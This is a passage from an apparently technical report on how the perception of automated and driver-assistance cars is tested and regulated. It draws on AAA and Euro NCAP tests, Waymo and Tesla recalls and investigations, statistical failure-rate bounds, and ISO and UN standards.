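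The Accord's result alone is weak evidence that the clothes caused the failures. If the clothes had made no difference, there would still have been a 22% chance that both of its successful night runs fell in the ordinary-clothes group. But Kidd and Spivey also found that another Honda never slowed for a mannequin in a reflective jacket. Together, the two results make it more likely that clothing affects Honda's systems, though the models and the clothing differed.

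Counting collisions also gives a car the same credit for every collision it avoids, however close it came. In its four successful daytime runs with the mannequin in high-visibility clothes, the Model 3 came within 4 to 10 cm of it. The Accord never came closer than 2.8 metres in the same condition. Braking about a hundredth of a second later would have used up most or all of the Model 3's margin.

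The Tesla's daytime result with ordinary clothes also depends on the test procedure. The car warned the driver in all five runs but never applied automatic braking. AAA's driver released the accelerator after the warning, and in three of the runs the electric motor slowed the car enough to avoid the mannequin. A driver who kept a foot on the accelerator would probably have hit it.

A commercial emergency braking system can pass the ordinary version of a test and fail when only the pedestrian's clothes or the lighting changes. Such a failure doesn't show how the same company would design perception for a driverless car, because emergency braking is a backup for a human driver and its developers have to limit unnecessary braking.

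### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP, the European organisation that rates new cars for safety, made robustness part of its crash avoidance score in January 2026. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that cars could score well in a narrow set of tests and then perform worse after small, realistic changes to those tests.

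Euro NCAP responded in part by widening its tests. The scenario in which the car ahead brakes used to have four test cases, but now covers eleven combinations of speed and seven points of impact. Euro NCAP also added "robustness layers", which change one aspect of a standard scenario, such as the lighting or the pedestrian's starting point. About 80% of the score for frontal collisions comes from the standard range of tests, 10% from a more difficult range and 10% from these layers.

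Euro NCAP checks the layers in different ways:

| What changes | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Speed, starting position or heading of the other road user | Manufacturer's prediction, checked in randomly selected track tests |
| Darkness, headlamp glare, street furniture, partial obstruction | Manufacturer's own data, with a track test if Euro NCAP asks for one |
| Rain, fog, dirt, low sun, unusual vehicles or clothing | Manufacturer's own data |

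For the first group, Euro NCAP selects one layer at random for each scenario. If the car does worse than predicted, it fails that layer, and Euro NCAP runs the remaining tests without that layer. A manufacturer can earn points for robustness only in scenarios where the car gets at least half of the standard points.

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies the track set-ups. In one, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h starts 3 metres from the point of impact instead of 4. This gives the car 0.7 seconds less to respond, enough time to travel 10 metres at 50 km/h. Euro NCAP classifies this as a test of decision and control, but it also leaves the perception system less time to detect the pedestrian. Other set-ups put a dark SUV behind the pedestrian's path, or a stopped car with its headlamps on in the next lane at night. Traffic lights appear in the frontal collision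 set-ups only as poles 12 cm thick that may clutter the view.

Before choosing the layers, Euro NCAP tried 20 variations on four unnamed cars. Some cars braked much less effectively when the testers added traffic cones or a parked car that did not hide the pedestrian. Changes in how the cars or pedestrians moved generally had a larger effect than changes in appearance or surroundings, but Palao and colleagues consider it too early to say which kind matters more. Their published results place each car in one of four bands, from no runs affected to all runs affected, so they show which cars were sensitive but not how much speed each car lost.

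The new requirements are an improvement, but they affect little of the score. Frontal collisions account for 60 of the 100 crash avoidance points, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. About a tenth of these are for robustness layers, so a car that fails every layer loses roughly 6 points. Euro NCAP also relies on the manufacturer's evidence for the conditions that most impair a camera, such as rain, dirt and low sun. Track testers would struggle to reproduce these conditions identically for every car, and a car that performs worse in them can still pass as long as the function remains available.

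Developers can also tune their systems to published test set-ups. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage developers to design for the mannequin rather than for people, and recommend varying its clothing. Choosing test changes at random makes such tuning harder, but manufacturers still know the full list of possible changes.

### Run counts, closed software and updates

Five runs per condition give only a rough estimate of a car's success rate. A car that avoids the mannequin all five times could still have a true success rate of only 55%. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time would take 59 successful runs in a row.

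Testers can learn more from the same number of runs by spreading them over related conditions. The Forester had 53 runs across 26 conditions, about two for each. Two successes are weak evidence about any single combination of clothes and lighting, but one collision in 53 runs is strong evidence that the car performs well across this set. This only works for questions about the set as a whole, because testers can easily miss a rare combination that always causes a failure.

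Closed software makes failures hard to explain. When the Tesla warned of the mannequin by day but didn't brake, its perception system had evidently detected something, so the braking decision is the more likely source of the problem. When the Accord neither warned nor braked at night, the detector may have missed the mannequin or detected it with too little confidence to trigger a response. Palao and colleagues argue that the cause of a failure matters little to consumers, who need to know only what the car does. But engineers need to know the cause, because training the detector on more night images won't fix a braking rule. In the Karlsruhe test, by contrast, the researchers could see the colour the pipeline reported, its confidence and which lights it classified as relevant.

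Results also go out of date. In AAA's 2019 tests, earlier versions of the same four models hit the mannequin in all 16 night runs. The newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20. Both hardware and software had changed, but a software update alone can also alter a car's behaviour. AAA lists each test car's mileage and tyre tread but not its software version, so a later tester can't be sure of testing the same system.

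The study of traffic signs is even harder to repeat because it doesn't name the car models. Wang and colleagues told the manufacturers what they had found, and the maker of car 2 may have fixed the fault since then, but nobody else can check this without knowing which model it is.

Euro NCAP now tests one function on public roads as well as on the track. Its testers check whether cars give the correct speed limit, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026), a news item from the European Transport Safety Council. On public roads they encounter worn, hidden and badly placed signs that nobody selected for the test, but they can't repeat an approach under identical conditions.

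## Evidence from public roads

Cars on public roads meet far more conditions than any test programme could stage. When something goes wrong, though, nobody can rerun the events that led up to it, and the company usually keeps the sensor logs. Outsiders therefore depend on official documents, which vary in how strong their evidence is. In a recall report, a manufacturer describes its own defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. When NHTSA opens an investigation, it publishes allegations it has not yet established. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't impose rules, publishes preliminary facts long before it names a probable cause.

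### Failures that Waymo has explained

In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped or slowed for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces this to prediction and planning. Its software has features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and drove on.

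The cars had already begun to yield, so testing the detector on images of school buses would not have revealed the fault. Testing the anti-blocking features might have missed it too, since those features had not caused such behaviour before the new release. Waymo knew of 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December.

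On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross and had slowed down. Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping, which is a fault in the car's response rather than its detection. But the filing doesn't give the system's depth estimate. If the estimate was too low, perception contributed as well.

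As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain of all 3,791 vehicles, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. This works only if someone can predict where and when roads will flood. About a month later, two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm, and the company suspended service in six cities (Dallas Observer, *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*, 2026).

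Perception played a clearer part in a recall over motorway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes these seven cases to the software giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning error and the second a perception error, but the report doesn't show which occurred in each car.

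### Seven thousand dark signals

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A pipeline that treats every unreadable signal as red would have left its car stuck at the first dark junction. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

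The cars also sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm the situation. So many asked at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already congested. Such a backlog can form even if every car recognises the dark signal correctly. For example, if the assistants could answer 10 requests a minute and 15 arrived, 300 requests would be waiting after an hour, and a new one would wait half an hour.

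Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing them may be difficult if the software and the remote assistants treat each vehicle as independent. A test of one car at one dark signal would not reveal this problem. Waymo paused its service and later began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would hesitate less. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

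### School buses after the recall

The software update did not end the school bus violations, which continued in Austin after the recall. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January 2026, the Austin school district had documented 23 violations since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's schools had documented nine since May 2025.

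The best-documented case happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus with strobing red lights and two extended stop arms. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, who answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car. Nobody was hurt.

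The assistant's answer was wrong, but the cause has not been established. The preliminary report doesn't describe what the assistant could see or why the software needed to ask. Strobing lamps can confuse a temporal filter, but that is only one possible reason for the software's question. The case also differs from the defect in the recall, where the software overrode a correct decision to wait. Fixing that defect would not have prevented this error, because a person supplied the wrong state of the signals.

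NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026 to assess whether Waymo's update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Its main reason was that most of the reported incidents occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished updating its cars. The query was still open at the start of December.

That is strong evidence that the update did not solve the whole problem, but it doesn't mean that violations became more frequent, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, while the period afterwards lasted almost a year. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and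 a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it.

### Red lights in Dallas and Joppa

In May 2026, a driver's dashcam recorded a Waymo car entering a Dallas junction on red. The witness told FOX 4 (*Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*) that the car crept forward as if to turn and then drove out into the traffic. Other drivers avoided it. Waymo said the light was "heavily dimmed" when seen from the right-turn lane. No official finding supports or contradicts Waymo's claim.

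Even if Waymo is right, a dim lamp explains only why the light was hard to read. It doesn't explain why the car went. Several failures fit the description:

- The detector may have read the red lamp as green.
- It may have read the lamp as switched off. Under the four-way-stop rule, the car could then have proceeded after stopping, while drivers on the cross street still had a green light.
- The pipeline may have matched the green light of another lane to the car's own.
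- It may have read red correctly and begun a right turn, which Texas allows on red after a stop, before the planner chose a different path.

The second possibility is the most interesting for testing, because a sensible rule for power cuts would become a hazard at a working signal. A tester would have to check both cases, since loosening the rule helps during a power cut but does harm when the signal is working. If Waymo's account is correct, the lamp's brightness depended on the viewing angle, so images darkened evenly by software would not be enough, and the test would need images taken from the turning lane.

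Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system, so the driver is supposed to catch such errors. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million vehicles, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The reports about red lights consisted of 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports. Four of the crashes caused injuries. In at least some of the crashes, the car apparently stopped completely and then drove on while the light was still red.

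A car that stops before running a red light has presumably registered some reason to stop, so a complete failure to detect the light probably doesn't explain those cases. The pipeline could have lost track of the red light later, applied another lane's green light, or planned badly despite reading the light correctly. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about the junction contributed. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem there, but doesn't describe the change. If the change applies only to that junction, the system may still fail at similar ones.

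NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline had to include the signal state that the system perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with map data, what the car planned to do and what the driver saw on the display. With these entries, an investigator could trace the error from the traffic signal to the braking and find its cause. At the time of the request, in December 2025, the agency had a total of 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports about red lights, wrong-way driving and lane violations.

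NHTSA also asked how many miles the cars had driven with the system switched on, a figure needed to calculate a failure rate from the reports. NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 February to answer. There seems to be no published finding on the cause.

### Cameras in glare and dust

The strongest official evidence of a perception problem concerns poor visibility. Tesla's Full Self-Driving relies only on cameras, and its software should detect when their view is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reviewed nine crashes, one of them fatal. In these crashes, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's records also showed crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

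The cameras missed an object, and the software that monitors them did not detect that they were performing poorly. The software failure matters more in a Level 2 car, because a driver who knows that the system can't detect objects may still brake. A benchmark that measures only the loss of mAP in fog would not test for the software failure.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitoring software in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. It upgraded the investigation on 18 March 2026, which is a step towards a possible recall but not a finding of a defect.

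In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asks for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to detect poor visibility and alert the driver. These are component-level measurements, but together with the car's speed they would show whether the car could stop in time.

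*Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026) reports that the investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It also describes a Tesla that hit a parked police car at a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was active, so the crash can't yet count as evidence about its perception.

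### How much driving without a failure is enough

These cases show that a failure can happen. Estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how many times it could have happened, including the times when nothing went wrong.

Suppose a car fails on each red-light approach with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of no failures in n approaches is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

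(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The same equation gives the earlier figure of 299 simulator runs for a violation rate of 1%. The bound is only an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower, but it is not necessarily zero.

If the car in the 230-minute Karlsruhe drive met a red light every two minutes, it made 115 approaches, and the bound is 3/115 = 2.6% per approach. For San Francisco's dark signals, 7,000 crossings without a failure would give a bound of 0.04%, or about one in 2,300. But Waymo's figure includes only successful crossings, so the bound doesn't strictly apply.

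To show that a car runs fewer than one red light in a million, a tester needs three million approaches without a violation. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in late 2025, according to NHTSA (2025). If its cars met one red light per mile, they would make three million approaches in about a week and a half. But at a rate of one failure per million approaches, the fleet would still run about two red lights a week.

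Each failure also increases the number of trials needed. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n with no failures in n trials, about 4.7/n with one, and 6.3/n with two. A tester who sees one violation therefore needs 4.7 million approaches to support the same claim.

The rule also applies to miles if failures occur at a constant average rate. After m miles without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/m per mile. US drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Showing that a fleet has a lower rate would take 300 million miles without a fatal crash, or almost three years at two million miles a week.

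A rate per mile can make a failure look rarer than it is in the situation that matters. Waymo's fleet received the 12 citations over seven weeks, or one per 1.2 million miles. The company's chief safety officer spoke of thousands of school bus encounters a week. If there were 2,000 a week, the fleet received about one citation per 1,200 encounters. At that rate, a track test with 300 encounters would have had about a 77% chance of finding no failures.

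The true rate was probably higher, because not every violation leads to a citation. If people notice only a share q of the failures, a clean record over n trials gives a bound of 3/(qn) instead of 3/n. If half of the failures go unnoticed, a tester needs twice as many trials for the same bound. Red-light violations are easy to overlook when nobody crashes. The Dallas case became public because another driver happened to have a camera.

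### Software updates and repeated conditions

The 3/n bound assumes that p stays the same, but each software update can change it. Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, and the release that caused the school bus defect came out the following month, so no amount of earlier driving could have ruled the defect out.

Restarting the mileage count after every software release is probably too strict, since most of the software usually stays the same. But carrying old miles over requires evidence that the change can't affect the behaviour in question. In the school bus case, a change to prediction altered what the car did at a stop it had already made correctly. If a release stays on the road for seven weeks, the fleet drives 14 million miles with it. With no failures, those miles alone show only that the failure rate is below one in 4.7 million miles, which is enough to rule out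 frequent violations but far too little for fatal crashes.

The other weak assumption is that failures are independent. Five of the six Phoenix events happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. If one car mishandles a closure or a set of signs, the next car with the same software is likely to mishandle it too. A fleet may therefore go for weeks without a failure and then have several in a few hours.

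For red lights, repeated visits to the same junction create a similar problem. If a tester records m approaches at each junction and the correlation between outcomes at the same junction is ρ, then n approaches are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take three million approaches, made up of 1,000 at each of 3,000 junctions:

| Correlation within a junction | Equivalent independent approaches | 95% upper bound with no failures |
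|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |
| 0.01 | About 273,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1,000 in a million |

In the last row, a junction either always causes a failure or never does, so driving through it again provides no new information. The incidents in Joppa suggest this pattern, though nobody has published the number of successful passes there. Driving through new junctions is therefore usually more informative than adding miles on familiar streets.

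Weather and power cuts create even larger clusters, because they affect many junctions at once. If a city has one major power cut every three years, a fleet could drive its 300 million miles and encounter only one. The 7,000 dark signals in San Francisco tested the rule for a single junction thousands of times, but they tested only once how the remote assistants cope with a city-wide failure, and that test went badly.

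The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the sample. Waymo started its Dallas service in February 2026, about three months before the red-light incident. Miles driven in Phoenix or San Francisco provide little evidence of how a vehicle will respond to a signal that looks dim from one particular lane in Dallas.

### What crash rates measure

In December 2025, Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the company's claim to be safer than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives a reduction of 80% for all injury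 crashes.

Newer public counts measure other things:

| Statistic | Figure | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo crashes with serious injuries, reported in December 2025 | 91% fewer than human drivers | A company figure that depends on the choice of human benchmark |
| Waymo crashes with any injury, reported in December 2025 | 80% fewer than human drivers | Same |
| US crashes involving automated driving systems, early 2026 | 118 in January, 88 in February, 31 in March | No mileage, and several companies combined |
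| Incidents on Austin's public dashboard, January to mid-May 2026 | 31, including two school bus violations | No mileage, and not all are crashes |

The last two rows come from the Dallas Observer. The fall from 118 crashes to 31 doesn't show that the cars became safer, since it could also reflect less driving or late reports. Waymo's percentages are more informative because they compare rates, and they are good evidence that its cars, as operated, injure fewer people than human drivers would.

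Injury statistics are much weaker evidence about perception. A perception error causes a crash only if the rest of the pipeline fails to correct it and another road user is in the wrong place. The statistics don't include the car that ran the red light in Dallas, because other drivers avoided it, or the school bus violations, because none of them led to a collision.

Crashes can also happen when perception works. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. She suffered minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a vehicle, and braked from 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h). Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings, which confirm the initial speed and the braking but not the moment of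 detection. NHTSA is examining, among other things, how the car should behave near a school at drop-off time. If Waymo's account is right, a lower speed might have helped, but a better detector would have made little difference.

An average can also hide poor performance in a rare condition. Suppose low sun accounts for 1% of a fleet's miles and makes crashes ten times as likely. The overall crash rate is then 0.99 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 times what it would be without the effect. A fleet that would otherwise have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would still have 78% fewer. Few people would notice the difference, even though the fleet's perception would be far from robust to low sun.

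Operators also withdraw their cars from some of the most difficult conditions. Waymo suspended or restricted driving during the power cut, near roads that might flood, and on motorways after the construction-zone failures. This makes the service safer, but it also removes those conditions from the mileage used to calculate the crash rate. A low rate may therefore reflect good perception, cautious planning, careful limits on where the cars drive, or all three. To distinguish these causes, a tester would need the rate of perception errors in each condition, along with the miles driven and the hours the fleet stayed off the road.

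## Standards and approval rules

Cars can only accumulate the mileage needed to demonstrate a low failure rate once they are in use, so companies and authorities need another basis for allowing them on the road. Engineering standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) provide part of that basis. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Regulations are law, and in Europe a company can't sell a type of car until an authority has approved it. These standards and regulations contain many numbers, but none of the documents discussed here sets a maximum rate at which a car may misread red lights.

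### Faults in the hardware and software

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Suppose a memory fault makes the front camera deliver the same image repeatedly. If the image shows a green light, the detector keeps reporting green, and new detections keep filling the ATLAS buffer after the real light has turned red. The three-second decay doesn't help because the detections never stop. Engineers can guard against this by numbering the images and treating a repeated number as a camera failure.

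Developers classify each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and whether a driver could prevent it. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. Running a red light can kill people, cars in cities encounter traffic lights on almost every trip, and nobody in a driverless car can brake, so this hazard would normally get level D. If an attentive driver could usually intervene, it might get level C.

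For level D, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). The target doesn't cover recognition errors on working hardware. Suppose a car's hardware meets the target, but its detector misreads one in 1,000 red lights for long enough to send the car through. If the car meets 20 red lights an hour, it runs one every 50 hours, which is two million times the rate the target allows for hardware failures.

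ISO published the second edition of ISO 26262 in 2018. UL Solutions' *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* describes plans for a third edition with updated requirements for software development.

### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that can arise without a fault, such as when a detector can't make out a traffic light against the low sun. These hazards come from "functional insufficiencies", which can lie in the specification of the whole vehicle's behaviour or in the specification or performance of its electronic parts. Failing to recognise a light in glare is a performance insufficiency. Autoware's rule of driving on if it has never registered a signal could be an insufficiency of specification, because the car would run a hidden red light even if every component worked as its developers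 intended.

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, and faults covered by ISO 26262. An attack that uses a printed patch beside a traffic light therefore falls under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155 on cybersecurity.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them:

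| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A red light on a clear day, which the pipeline recognises from 170 metres | Low sun behind the lamp, which tests have shown to delay recognition until the car can't stop |
| **Unknown** | An unfamiliar lamp housing that nobody has tested but the detector would recognise | A lamp that looks dim only from the turning lane, before anyone has noticed the problem |

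The developer has to show that the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is low enough. For known scenarios, such as driving in low sun, engineers can test the car and then add a lens hood, retrain the detector or exclude the condition from the operational design domain.

Developers cannot write a test for an unknown scenario, so they look for such scenarios by driving in varied places, combining conditions at random in simulation and studying incidents. If Waymo's account of the Dallas red light is right, the incident moved one scenario from unknown to known but did not by itself make it less hazardous.

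A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate can be used to estimate how often unknown scenarios will appear, even though their total number can't be counted. Suppose a developer has recorded 2,000 misread traffic lights and sorted them by cause. If 40 of the causes have occurred only once, the probability that the next misread light has a new cause is about 40/2,000 = 2%. The estimate assumes that driving conditions stay the same, so it would not hold in a new city. It also can't account for errors that nobody recorded, and it doesn't measure how dangerous a new cause would be.

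Under ISO 21448, the developer sets the numerical thresholds. The developer first chooses an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of harm, and then derives a validation target from it, such as the number of hours the car must drive without an incident. Two companies can therefore follow the same process and accept different risks. The standard also has clauses on evaluating the residual risk, recommending release and observing the system in operation.

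The 2022 edition is still the published one. ISO had a second edition at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

### Machine learning, scenarios and safety cases

ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS) published in December 2024, extends the two standards above to machine learning. ISO can publish a PAS faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to set safety requirements for a trained model, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and monitor the model in use. For traffic lights, the data might have to include every lamp class in dry weather, rain and snow, by day and by night. With the 25 ATLAS classes, this makes 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 combinations. The rarest ATLAS category has 20 labels, or about three for each of its six combinations, which is far too few for a meaningful score in each. But ISO/PAS 8800 sets no fixed minimum number of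 images.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks, not only those in vehicles. Part 1 (2021) is an overview, and Part 2 (2023) is about formal methods, such as the proofs of local robustness described earlier. The user chooses the bound on the changes that a proof covers, so there is still the problem of finding a bound that fits glare.

ISO 34502, from 2022, describes how to build test scenarios for automated driving. It groups disturbances by whether they affect perception, traffic or vehicle control. A perception disturbance can come from the car's sensors (e.g. dirt on a lens), the surroundings (e.g. fog) or the object being detected (e.g. a dark vehicle that reflects little light). These categories would be useful for organising tests of traffic light perception, but the standard applies to limited-access highways, where traffic lights are rare.

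Two broader documents cover the whole vehicle. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on the design, verification and validation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. UL 4600, a US standard whose third edition dates from 2023, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product has to address. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600 requires developers to link claims in the safety case to measurements that would show when a claim no longer holds, but it does not set a pass mark for perception.

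A car can miss a red light for several reasons, each with its own documents:

| Why the car runs the light | Main document | What the developer has to show | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera repeats an old image | ISO 26262 | The car detects the fault and responds safely | Target for random hardware failures |
| Low sun washes out the lamp | ISO 21448 | The remaining risk is acceptable | Developer's choice |
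| The training images lack the arrow on the lamp | ISO/PAS 8800 | The data suit the conditions of use | Developer's choice |
| A tiny change in the pixels turns the output from red to green | ISO/IEC 24029 | How the network behaves within a stated bound | Developer's choice |
| Someone has put a printed patch beside the lamp | ISO/SAE 21434 | The developer has assessed and reduced the threat | None for recognition |
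| A software update makes the planner ignore a correctly read light | UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083 | The argument for the whole car still holds after the update | Developer's choice |

The divisions are clear only once someone knows the cause of a failure. After the Dallas incident, outsiders could not tell whether the detector, the matching step or the planner had failed. Some failures come from how components interact, like the wrong match in the hidden-lamp example. ISO 21448 covers this kind of insufficiency, but the developer will find it only by analysing the heading and map errors together.

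### UN regulations

Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations under a 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a single approval can open many markets. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, came into force in 2021. It covers Level 3 driving on motorways and similar roads, at first up to 60 km/h and since 2023 up to 130 km/h.

Regulation No. 157 requires a system with a top speed of 60 km/h to detect road users at least 46 metres ahead, and testers check this distance. A car that immediately brakes at 3 m/s² can stop from 60 km/h in that distance. The regulation sets no similar distance for recognising a traffic light. For vehicles that cut in, its guidance includes a model of a competent and careful human driver, who reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²).

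More general rules followed in June 2026, when the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for such systems. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement and is for countries where an authority approves vehicles. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States.

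Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation takes effect in a country only through that country's own legislation, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

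Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft of the global regulation, quotes a requirement that the system "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements. Manufacturers need a safety case, a safety management system with regular audits, and evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads. After launch, they must also monitor their cars and report safety-relevant events.

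This choice was deliberate. At a March meeting, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that both texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Under the proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer explains how it defines and uses this benchmark, and no approach counts as better than the others. The manufacturer's choice can decide whether a car passes. Suppose one company estimates from police data that careful drivers run one red light in 50,000, and another estimates from test drives that they run one in 200,000. A car that runs one in 100,000 would be safer than the first benchmark but not the second.

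### Approval in the European Union

The EU has had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking. Its definition of operational safety explicitly covers hazards from false and missed detections and from fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. Manufacturers must also demonstrate "adequate robustness" of the perception system against sensor malfunctions and adverse conditions, but the regulation does not define "adequate".

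For collisions, the requirements are far more exact. If a vehicle cuts in front of the automated car, the car has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β the maximum braking rate, ρ the time the car needs to start emergency braking and τ the time until the brakes reach full force. For a car whose passengers wear seat belts, the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 50 km/h, the limit is 13.9/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.41 seconds, or about 20 metres. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

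This behavioural rule indirectly limits how slow perception can be. If a pipeline took 184 milliseconds to react, which is the average for ATLAS at traffic lights, and gained no time from detecting the vehicle earlier, the car would need to brake at about 6.5 m/s² instead of 6 m/s².

The regulation applies this rule in all environmental conditions, including on wet roads. But with the pessimistic friction value from Vassilev and colleagues, the car brakes at about 2.5 m/s² and needs 39 metres to eliminate the same speed difference, so it could not meet the rule by braking alone.

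The car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h when the car is travelling at 60 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

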